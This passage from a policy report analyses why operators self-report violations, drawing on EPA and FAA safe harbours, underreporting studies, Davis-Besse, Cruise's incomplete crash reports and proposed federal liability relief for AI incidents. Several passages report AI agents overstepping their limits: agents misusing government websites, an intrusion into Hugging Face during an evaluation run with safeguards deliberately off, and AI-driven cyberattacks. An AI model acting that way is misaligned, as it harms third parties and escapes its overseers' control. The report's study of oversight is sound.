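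| Change to the invented case | *r* + *D* ($ million) | *s* + *H* ($ million) | Reporting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 80 | 25.25% |
| The state waives the fine for developers that report | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| The law raises the maximum fine to $50 million | 20.2 | 129 | 15.7% |
| The other costs of disclosure fall by half | 10.2 | 80 | 12.75% |

Waiving the fine moves the threshold by a quarter of a percentage point. If fines were the only costs, the same waiver would have cut it from 20% to zero. When the fine is small compared with the other costs, a regulator that waives it gives up little and will probably get little in return. If the developer estimates a 20% chance of discovery, silence costs it $16 million on average and disclosure costs at least $20 million, so the state would have to pay the company more than $4 million to make disclosure cheaper than silence.

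The result also depends heavily on *H*, which nobody can measure in advance. If the lawyers had put it at $19 million instead of $79 million, the threshold would be above 100%, and the developer would stay silent even if it was sure to be caught. For a company with a lot at stake, better detection and cheaper disclosure are likely to encourage self-reporting more than forgiving the fine would. A regulator can make disclosure cheaper by keeping reports confidential, though the public then learns less.

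### The EPA's Audit Policy

The best-known American safe harbour for companies is the Audit Policy of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose main text, *Incentives for Self-Policing*, dates from 2000. The policy divides a penalty into a part that reflects the gravity of the violation and a part that recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions does not pay the first part. The EPA may still collect the second, but it can waive it if the savings were insignificant.

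The nine conditions are:

1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
2. The discovery was voluntary, so it did not come from monitoring or auditing that a law, permit or order required.
3. The company told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law sets a shorter time.
4. It did so before the government or a third party had found the violation or was about to.
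5. It corrected the violation and repaired any damage, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that site in the past three years, and was not part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
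9. The company cooperated with the EPA.

A company that fails only the first condition, perhaps because an employee stumbled on the problem, still gets 75% off the gravity part of the penalty. The full waiver is reserved for companies that look for violations. This makes sense because an audit produces a written list of violations, and a company that expects to pay the full penalty for each one may choose not to audit. The EPA also generally does not recommend criminal charges against a company that qualifies, unless its managers concealed or condoned the violation, but this protection does not cover individual employees.

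The chlorine plant that skipped a valve test could try to use the policy, since the EPA has its own rule on testing such equipment. Suppose a voluntary audit finds the gap on 1 June. If the deadlines ran from that day, the company would have to write to the EPA by 22 June and test the valve by 31 July. But under the policy, a violation counts as discovered once any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for thinking that it has, or may have, occurred. The supervisor who postponed the test in March arguably had one, so the 21-day reporting period may have ended before any senior manager heard of the problem. This definition is hard on a company whose staff keep quiet, but it gives managers a good reason to want bad news quickly.

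The plant could lose the discount in other ways too. A gap found in the compliance audit required every three years would probably not count as discovered voluntarily. A relief valve rusted shut on a full tank of chlorine might count as an imminent danger. And the company would be too late if the technician told the EPA first, so her ability to report raises *p* and also gives the company a reason to report quickly.

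Even a successful disclosure settles the matter only with the EPA. OSHA could still cite the plant for the same missed test, and a neighbour could still sue. For many violations, the company also doesn't learn right away whether it qualified. The online system that companies have used since 2015 automatically resolves some routine breaches of chemical reporting rules. For most other violations, the system only acknowledges receipt, and the EPA makes a decision only if it later considers enforcement.

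Letting the EPA recover the savings keeps a company from coming out ahead of its honest competitors by skipping a costly duty and then confessing. But a company that hands back what it saved ends up roughly where it would have been if it had complied, so any further deterrence has to come from the other drawbacks of disclosure and the risk of failing one of the nine conditions.

### The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program

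The FAA's self-reporting programme lets airlines, repair stations, aircraft manufacturers and other companies that hold FAA certificates correct their violations under the agency's supervision. An airline that finds it has missed an inspection notifies the agency immediately, stops the violation, and normally sends a written report within ten working days. The report explains what happened, how long it lasted and how the airline found it. It also proposes what the FAA calls a *comprehensive fix*, with a schedule and a named person responsible for each part.

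The FAA accepts the disclosure in place of a civil penalty if the case meets five conditions. The airline must have reported the violation before the agency learned of it in some other way. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not cast doubt on whether the airline is fit to hold its certificate. The airline must have stopped the violation at once, to the FAA's satisfaction. It must also have a comprehensive fix, finished or under way, that the FAA finds satisfactory and that includes a later self-audit to check that the fix worked.

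An FAA inspector monitors the repair, and the agency closes the case with a *letter of correction* once it is satisfied. If the airline doesn't make the repair, the FAA can reopen the case and seek a penalty. The EPA usually learns about the repair from the company's own certificate, whereas the FAA's forgiveness depends on a repair that its inspectors can watch. Federal rules also generally protect these disclosures from public release. In the formula, the FAA reduces both *r* and *D*, while the EPA mostly reduces *r*.

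The FAA's programme excludes deliberate violations. If the FAA regulated the chlorine plant, the plant would have trouble qualifying because the supervisor postponed the test on purpose, even if he then forgot to rebook it. The exclusion keeps an airline from knowingly flying an aircraft that is overdue for inspection and confessing afterwards, but it also gives a company a reason to describe a deliberate shortcut as an oversight.

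A case at Southwest Airlines showed what happens when nobody enforces the conditions. In March 2007 the airline disclosed that it had missed required checks for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s, and an FAA inspector accepted the disclosure. According to the FAA's later penalty announcement, the airline had operated almost 60,000 flights with those aircraft while the checks were overdue, and it flew them another 1,451 times after discovering the omission. Six of the aircraft had fatigue cracks. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, after two of its own inspectors had raised the alarm, and the airline settled for $7.5 million the following year. The programme required the airline to stop the violation at once, but the safe harbour failed because the official in charge treated the disclosure as if it had fixed the problem.

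### A federal offer in November 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the US government began to consider something similar for AI incidents. President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had misused government websites, the task force first warned that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was not optional and that it would not tolerate late reports. RMF24 pointed out in its Polish report *AI Incident* that the statement named no penalties. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said in mid-October that it was considering mandatory reporting for AI developers.

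A month later, on 12 November, the task force met at the White House. Its officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. They argued that the standards by which agencies take action after such incidents may be out of date and may discourage companies from sharing important information. This account comes from an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, as relayed by Shorouk News in an Arabic report, *US Recommendation to AI Companies on Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*.

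Other accounts describe different beneficiaries. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, which draws on a statement from the administration, officials discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

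These versions could all be partly right, but the difference matters because a bank that suffers an attack would be confessing to something different from a developer whose agent carries one out. In October Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Relief for the developer would be a considerable retreat from that position, though relief for the bank would be consistent with it.

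### Would the relief produce more reports?

The case for the proposal rests largely on speed. If AI can find and exploit a software flaw within days, an early warning from the first victim may protect hundreds of others, which is worth giving up some fines. Carol Tomé, the chief executive of UPS, said that companies used to take perhaps seven days to repair a vulnerability and that this is now too long, according to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026). Another argument is fairness. A company's defences may have been sensible in the spring but hopeless by the autumn, and fining it would mainly teach other companies to keep quiet.

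The formula suggests that the effect of relief would depend on who gets it and on what terms. Suppose an electricity company has suffered a breach. If it reports the breach, it faces a $5 million fine and $5 million in other costs. If it stays silent and the breach is discovered, it faces a $10 million fine and $10 million in other costs. Reporting is therefore the less expensive choice when the probability of detection is above 10/20, or 50%. If the regulator waives the fine only for companies that report, the threshold falls to 5/20, or 25%. But if the regulator stops fining all breached companies, whether they report or not, the threshold is 5/10, or 50% again, so the government would lose the fines without making this company any more willing to report.

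The frontier developer in the earlier example would barely respond to either version, because its fine was small and federal agencies cannot waive a state fine. Private lawsuits would also remain possible. According to legal experts cited in the same report on who should bear the costs, plaintiffs could sue the company that made a rogue agent, the company that deployed it, the company it breached, or several of these over one incident. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) describes an administration that had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Having seen that position in October, a developer might doubt that a promise of leniency made in November would last.

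The main objection is that relief could excuse negligence. A company that neglected its security for years could blame its breach on AI, and in 2026 that would often be hard to disprove. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the privacy group EPIC, makes a related argument against a Senate bill that would limit technology companies' liability and state enforcement against them. As the title indicates, EPIC objects partly to the timing, since the bill would relax the pressure on companies just as the threats were growing.

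The electricity company example shows that the objection has merit. Suppose the company's chance of discovery is 40%. Before the waiver is offered, it stays silent, and a breach costs it an average of 0.4 × $20 million, or $8 million, in fines and other consequences. With a waiver for companies that report, it reports the breach and loses $5 million. The government gets its report, but the company now has $3 million less reason to prevent the next breach. A fine of just under $3 million for companies that report would still have led it to report, while keeping almost all the deterrence. This is Kaplow and Shavell's result with the other costs added, and it favours a discount over a complete waiver.

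A waiver would save the developer $200,000 out of more than $20 million, which is unlikely to make it either more willing to report or less careful. Relief large enough to change what companies report is also large enough to change how careful they are. Supporters and critics of the proposal tend to emphasise only one of these effects.

Limiting the relief to 12 months helps a little. A company that knows the offer will expire has a reason to report old lapses now, and less reason to count on forgiveness for future ones. The possibility of an extension weakens both effects. Agencies would also have to decide whether the period covers incidents that happen during the year or reports made during it, because only the second would bring out older lapses.

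The EPA and the FAA have dealt with much of the negligence problem by excluding the worst cases. Agencies could refuse relief to a company that had ignored a known flaw, had suffered a similar breach before or had reported the problem only after a journalist contacted it. They could also require a repair by a fixed date and check that it was done, which the FAA neglected to do at Southwest. The task force was reportedly concerned for organisations that had recently had reasonable protections in place, and an agency would have to define "reasonable" before it received the first claim.

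None of this raises the chance that a company that stays silent will be caught. According to CNA, AI firms often disclosed the incidents of 2026 weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, seemed to recognise the problem in October, when he said in a television interview that the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance. In the developer's case, raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 30% would make reporting the better choice with or without a waiver.

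## How complete and truthful are self-reports when someone checks?

If operators report mainly when they expect someone to find out, their reports should be least complete where nobody checks. This is hard to test because unreported violations don't appear in the regulator's files. Researchers need a second source that doesn't depend on operators being open about their lapses, such as an inspection, an insurance claim or a video.

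### Four ways for a report to fail

Information about a lapse can be lost at several points before it reaches the regulator. In the case of the chlorine plant that skipped a valve test, it could be lost at any of them.

| Failure | At the chlorine plant | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not detecting | Nobody notices that the test is overdue | An inspector compares the schedule with the log |
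| Not classifying as reportable | Managers know about the missed test but decide that no reporting rule covers it | Someone else applies the rule to the same facts |
| Reporting late | The company finds the gap in June and reports it in October | The dates in the company's own records |
| Reporting falsely | The company tells the regulator that it tested the valve in March | The valve itself, or a technician who knows better |

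Self-reporting can fall short because the operator misses a lapse, misclassifies it, or reports it late or untruthfully, and these causes need different remedies. Heavier penalties for lying do not help when the company never noticed the lapse, nor does better monitoring when a manager reads the rule too generously. The losses also compound. An operator that detects 80% of its reportable lapses, classifies 80% of those correctly and reports 90% of the remainder on time and truthfully files good reports on only 58% of all its reportable lapses. Most studies can measure the total shortfall but not how much each cause contributes.

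### A randomised test in Norway

Regulators tend to inspect the companies they already suspect, so comparing inspected companies with the rest can mislead. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) avoided this problem because the Norwegian environmental agency chose companies at random.

In 2007 the agency began enforcing rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys, electronics and construction products. It randomly assigned some of the roughly 2,000 importers on its list to a visit from an official and others to a self-audit. Officials filled in a form of about eight pages during their visits, and companies doing a self-audit filled in the same form and posted it back. Agency staff then read each form and decided whether it showed a violation.

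Between 2008 and 2010 the agency carried out 114 visits and 420 self-audits. It found at least one violation in 54% of the visits and 30% of the self-audits. Companies were assigned to one or the other at random, so the two groups should have broken the rules about equally often. Self-audits therefore revealed about five violators for every nine that visits would have revealed. The paper describes this as 80% fewer, but its figures give 44% fewer; the rate for visits was 80% higher than the rate for self-audits. If the visiting officials missed some violations, the share that companies reported was even lower.

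It is less clear how much of the gap was dishonesty. The 2012 paper uses the term "evasive reporting", while the abstract of the journal version (Telle 2013) uses "under-reporting". The second term is safer, because an importer who doesn't know that a substance is restricted won't know to report selling it. The agency also recorded only whether a company had broken a rule, not how seriously, so the missing violations may have been minor. The agency had barely supervised these trading companies before 2007, and a nuclear plant with resident inspectors might report much more reliably.

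The agency also sent some companies in the experiment a letter announcing that it would audit more often, but this had no detectable effect on whether they complied. Actual audits did improve compliance. Inspectors or self-audits found violations at 26% of companies that the agency had audited the year before, compared with 41% of those it had not. An inspector's visit lowered the later violation rate by about 28 percentage points and a self-audit by about 12. Part of this improvement may not be real, since most of the later checks were self-audits and some companies may have learned which answers cause trouble.

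Telle suspects that the letter failed because the agency usually answered a first violation with a warning, so a company could wait until an official caught it. American evidence is consistent with this. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, the legal scholar Jodi Short, who studied hundreds of industrial facilities, says that companies keep their promises to police themselves under certain conditions, and that monitoring them works better than warning them.

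### What companies choose to confess

The Norwegian companies had to fill in a form, but under the EPA's Audit Policy, companies choose whether to disclose violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared 137 self-disclosed cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with the violations that the EPA found through its ordinary enforcement.

Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations but only 17.0% of those the EPA found itself. In one batch of 600 violations the agency publicised, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

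A missing notification can be serious, for example if firefighters don't know what is in a burning building. So Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines the EPA would have imposed before any discount, and these too suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious.

Part of the difference has innocent explanations. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, so the worst emissions could not have appeared among the disclosures. Three very large cases accounted for 1,493 of the 3,400 violations. The EPA's ordinary cases also reflect what its inspectors were looking for. The comparison therefore can't show how many illegal emissions companies left unreported, but it does fit the incentives they face. A company that admits to a missing form usually risks little beyond the fine, while one that admits to polluting a river invites lawsuits and may have to rebuild part of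 its plant. A regulator that counts disclosures without considering how serious the violations are will overestimate its policy's success.

Studies disagree about whether inspections and enforcement prompt companies to disclose their own violations. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation to the EPA if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Stafford's *The consequences of environmental self-policing* (2007) also found more disclosure among hazardous waste facilities that inspectors visited often. Stretesky's *Corporate self-policing and the environment* (2006) found no such effect when it compared 551 companies that had used the EPA's self-disclosure policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had not used it but had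 been caught breaking an environmental law.

The choice of comparison group may explain much of the disagreement. Inspections are one of the main ways companies get caught, so the 551 caught companies had probably been inspected more than the average company. If inspections lead some companies to confess and catch others before they do, comparing the two groups will tend to hide the effect of inspections on confession. The result is still a useful warning that companies that confess and companies that get caught can have similar histories with the regulator. Stretesky also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that they used it more for violations of reporting rules than for emissions violations, as Pfaff and Sanchirico had found with different data.

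### Do companies that confess behave better afterwards?

A regulator with too few inspectors would like to know whether it can leave a company alone after a voluntary disclosure. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They reasoned that a company that really checks its equipment should have fewer accidents, so they counted sudden releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and tank ruptures.

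On average, facilities that disclosed a violation and committed to police themselves had fewer of these releases afterwards, and regulators inspected them less. But Toffel and Short found evidence of both effects only at facilities that already had clean records, and not at those with a worse history. In the journal version, published under a slightly different subtitle (Toffel and Short 2011), they conclude more generally that companies which disclosed and made this commitment improved their compliance and environmental performance, and so had earned the lighter scrutiny.

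This is encouraging, but the release figures came from the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, which relies on facilities' own reports. A facility that got better at hiding spills would look the same in that data as one that got better at preventing them. Companies also chose whether to disclose, and hiring a good safety manager might have led a company both to disclose and to improve.

Two EPA inspectors who spoke to Toffel and Short disagreed about how to interpret a disclosure. One said she would be less suspicious of a company that came forward, while the other said he would be more suspicious, since a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them elsewhere.

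The studies also conflict on which facilities receive less scrutiny. In the 2008 air pollution study, facilities with clean records did. In Stafford's study of hazardous waste, facilities that disclosed violations also faced fewer inspections, but those with poor records benefited more. The two studies covered different laws and used different data, so both results could be right. If the hazardous waste pattern is common, a company with a bad record could report missing paperwork and get fewer visits from the inspectors most likely to find more serious violations.

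### Injuries that never reach the log

Workplace injuries offer a better check, because insurers or hospitals often hold a second record of the injury. Most US employers with more than ten staff must keep a log of work injuries that need more than first aid, lead to days off or restrict what the worker can do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates national injury rates from a survey of these employers.

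To estimate how many injuries are missing, researchers match the employers' records with workers' compensation claims and other sources. The simplest method, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that the two lists are independent:

total injuries ≈ (injuries on list A × injuries on list B) / injuries on both lists

Suppose employers log 60 injuries, insurers receive 50 claims from the same workers, and 30 injuries appear on both lists. The logs contain 30 of the 50 claims, or 60%. If the logs also contain 60% of all injuries, there were about 100 injuries, and the employers missed about 40.

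*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) applied this kind of matching in Michigan for 1999 to 2001 and estimated about three times as many injuries and illnesses as the official survey did. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. A broken leg is likely to appear on both lists and a sore wrist on neither, which would make even this estimate too low. Clerical errors that keep two records of the same injury from matching would make it too high. The official survey also left out some workers, such as the self-employed, so underreporting by employers does not explain the whole gap.

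Much of the underreporting probably arises when someone classifies the injury. Employers must log a cut that a doctor closes with stitches, but not the same cut closed with adhesive strips, which counts as first aid. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed occupational health practitioners for a 2009 report, and more than a third said they had been pressured to give workers insufficient treatment to keep an injury out of the log. Such treatment would make the injury look minor in the clinic's notes too, so an auditor who compared them with the log would find nothing wrong.

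A clearer reporting threshold does not guarantee complete reporting. Since 2015, employers have had to tell OSHA within 24 hours if a work accident leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. These events leave little room for interpretation, yet OSHA estimated after the first year that employers might be failing to report half of them or more. Small employers in particular may not have known about the rule.

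### Late reports on medical devices

The FDA divides the duty to report problems with medical devices between the manufacturer and the hospital that uses the device. A manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction within 30 calendar days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports. The manufacturer counts as aware as soon as any of its employees is, a rule much like the EPA's definition of discovery.

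Hospitals have ten working days to report a death or serious injury involving a medical device. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer alone. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. If an infusion pump seriously injures a patient, the hospital may therefore report only to the company that built the pump, and the FDA depends on that company to pass the information on.

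A medical device manufacturer's report of an adverse event should include the date the company learned of the event, so outsiders can check how long the company took to report it. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., BMJ, 2025) examined this delay using about 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022.

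| Time from the manufacturer's notification to the FDA's receipt | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 15.5% |

Two thirds of the clearly late reports arrived after more than six months. Slow paperwork might make a company miss a 30-day deadline by a week or two, but a delay of half a year suggests that it lost track of the complaint, or first decided that it did not have to report the event and later changed its mind. Three manufacturers sent more than half of the late reports, so the average is a poor guide to a typical company, and the FDA could remove much of the delay by dealing with a few firms.

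The missing dates may be the more worrying figure, because nobody can enforce a deadline without knowing when the reporting period began. About one report in six or seven left that date out or gave one that made no sense. The study also relies on dates that manufacturers supplied, and it does not cover events they never reported.

### A false assurance at Davis-Besse

The operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio gave the NRC false information about its inspections of the reactor vessel's lid, known as the head. In early 2001, workers at another plant found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes, or nozzles, that pass through the head. In August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors what they knew about their own nozzles, and told the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by 31 December or explain why they could wait.

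FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown. In letters and meetings that autumn, it described its past inspections of the head as more thorough than they had been. Boric acid deposits from leaking cooling water had kept staff from seeing parts of the head, and in 2000 staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits running down it.

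The NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant but accepted a compromise shutdown date of 16 February 2002, 47 days after its original deadline. In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle noticed that the nozzle had moved. When they cleared away the deposits, they found a hole where acid had eaten through about six inches (15 centimetres) of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

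The plant stayed shut for two years. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history, and the company paid it. In 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. Juries later convicted two of those employees.

The false statements came to light because of a repair the plant had to make anyway, not because the NRC checked them. The repair exposed the hole, and investigators then went back to the letters describing the earlier inspections. If the nozzle had been sound, probably no one would have challenged those descriptions. False claims about completed inspections are hard to catch because nothing visible contradicts them until the equipment fails or someone takes it apart.

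### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met officials from several agencies. According to a review by a law firm that Cruise had hired, they planned to play the video without commentary, but connection problems interfered and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, required written reports of serious crashes involving automated vehicles. Cruise's report that day described the collision but omitted the dragging. A follow-up report about ten days later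 omitted it too.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the full video. On 24 October the department suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, partly because Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

The fines came later and were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The California Public Utilities Commission collected $112,500, NHTSA $1.5 million and the Justice Department $500,000. In its settlement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, whereas the law firm's earlier review had found no proof that staff set out to deceive regulators. The suspension harmed the company far more than the fines did. Cruise withdrew its whole driverless fleet, its chief executive resigned, and at the end of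 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

A crash report like this one can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Regulators can reduce this risk by asking for the raw material along with the summary. Two agencies that have received the same recording can also compare what they know, which seems to be roughly how the California officials found out. At Davis-Besse, the evidence was under a crust of acid inside a sealed building, and it took months longer to come out.

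### AI incidents in investors' filings

Researchers have looked for a similar outside check on AI companies in public companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A 2026 study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* searched these filings for 307 AI incidents and found that companies had disclosed seven of them, or 2.3%.

Disclosure under securities law generally depends on whether an event is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important, so it doesn't follow that companies hid the other 300 from safety regulators. A chatbot that gives a few hundred people dangerous medical advice may be a grave safety failure but have no visible effect on a company with $300 billion in yearly revenue. A software fault that costs a small company its main customer could be material without endangering anyone. A company with no publicly traded securities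 generally doesn't file these reports at all, however dangerous its models are.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, but many of the passages were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. Lawyers write such passages partly to protect the company from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned. A warning that AI systems could produce harmful results serves that purpose whether or not one of them recently did.

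In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the SEC to define which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures and major outages. Their model is the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires a public company to disclose a material incident within four business days. A clearer definition would leave less to the company's judgement and make a later count of undisclosed incidents much more informative. Under the cybersecurity rule, however, the four days start only when the company decides that the incident is material. A company that takes three months to decide may still meet the deadline, although the rule prohibits unreasonable delay. Such a delay is worse for people the same fault could harm in the meantime than it is for investors.

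### More reports, fewer accidents

The number of reports a regulator receives is roughly the number of events multiplied by the share that operators report. Suppose an industry has 100 dangerous faults in one year and reports 30% of them. The next year it has only 80, but better monitoring and a new hotline raise the share reported to 60%. The regulator receives 30 reports in the first year and 48 in the second, a 60% rise, even though the number of faults fell by 20%.

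A rule change can quickly have the same effect. Before 2015, federal OSHA rules required employers to report hospital admissions only when an accident hospitalized at least three workers. When OSHA lowered the threshold to one worker and added amputations and the loss of an eye, it received more than 10,000 reports in the first year, although the machines had not become more dangerous.

A falling count can mean that people are reporting less, even if operations are no safer. If a factory pays its staff a bonus for every month without a recorded injury, the records may improve while the injuries continue. Anyone judging an operator by its reports should compare them with events that are harder to hide, usually deaths, because a death involves a doctor, a family and often the police. If reports of minor events double while deaths stay level or fall, people are probably reporting more of what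 happens. If both rise, the industry may well be getting more dangerous. Deaths in nuclear power and at AI developers are too rare for this comparison, but a regulator there can look at how operators found the events they reported. It would be a good sign if staff found more faults during planned checks and accidents or outsiders revealed fewer, even if the total rose.

Counts of AI incidents need particular caution. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, keeps revising its figures, including those for past years. The count for the latest year may therefore be too low until volunteers and editors catch up. The database also relies heavily on news coverage, so its counts rise when journalists take more interest in AI. California has legally required developers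 to report critical safety incidents only since January 2026, so there will be no earlier official figures to compare with the first yearly totals. A developer with five reports may have had more accidents than a developer with none, or it may just have looked harder for them.

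## What do reports from other parties add, and where do they fall short?

Other parties can correct an operator's account or report what it leaves out. California regulators learned from another agency that a Cruise taxi had dragged a pedestrian, and Norwegian officials who visited importers found violations far more often than the importers' own audits did. But employees, victims, hired auditors, outside testers and government inspectors see different parts of an operation, and they have their own reasons to speak up or keep quiet.

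### Employees and the risk of retaliation

Employees, such as the technician at the chlorine plant, are often the only people who can see a procedural failure before it does harm. They may report out of conscience, fear for their own safety or anger at a supervisor, but even a report made in anger can be accurate. Employees are more likely to be wrong about the context. The technician, for example, may not know that another crew tested the valve under a different work order.

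Retaliation is the main obstacle to reports from employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion article by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), describes two cases at OpenAI. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell who is right, so a dismissal like this can discourage other employees from reporting even if it wasn't retaliation.

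### How NASA keeps a pilot's name from the FAA

Aviation reduces this risk by keeping reporters' names from anyone who could punish them. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier and told their own company, but the warning never reached other airlines. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the pilots' and aircraft owners' association AOPA, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to a 1974 crash investigation that revealed poor sharing of information.

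The FAA started the programme in April 1975 and signed an agreement in August for NASA to run it. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who had strayed from his assigned altitude had little reason to tell the agency. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency expected more reports if NASA received the raw accounts and kept everyone in them anonymous. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots, and NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA, an airline or a similar organisation.

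NASA removes the identifying details from each report. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it doesn't, an analyst can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Staff also delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the account. If the hazard is urgent, NASA promptly alerts the FAA, but only after removing these details.

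The returned strip also serves as proof that the pilot filed a report. Suppose a pilot enters restricted airspace by mistake and a radar operator notices. The FAA can pursue the case because it learned of the violation from someone other than NASA. It may formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he can prove that he sent NASA a report in time. He has ten days from the violation, or from the date he learned of it or should have.

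The waiver also requires that the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The programme's promise of confidentiality excludes accidents and crimes too. NASA forwards accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, and crime reports to the FAA and the Justice Department, with the reporter's name attached.

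The ten-day limit works well because pilots often have to decide whether to file before they know if the FAA noticed anything. If they file just in case, NASA may hear about a lapse that nobody else would have reported. But the waiver is worth most to pilots who think someone saw them, so the reports are a skewed sample of what goes wrong. NASA also doesn't normally verify the accounts, and after returning the strip, it can no longer call the reporter. If the chemical industry had such a system, companies could learn that valve tests are easy to forget, but a regulator couldn't find out which plant had forgotten one.

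### What victims can see

Victims usually notice the harm before they know its cause. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later and said that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the evaluation that led to the intrusion. Hugging Face could study the traces on its own servers, but it could not have learned from them that OpenAI had left the safeguards off deliberately.

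A victim wants the damage to stop and may want compensation. These are strong motives to report, but also to exaggerate the damage or blame the company with the most money. A business that depends on the operator's products may prefer to settle privately.

### The road test that caught Volkswagen

Independent testers can look for problems before anyone gets hurt. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. The group expected good results and hoped to use them to argue for cleaner diesels in Europe.

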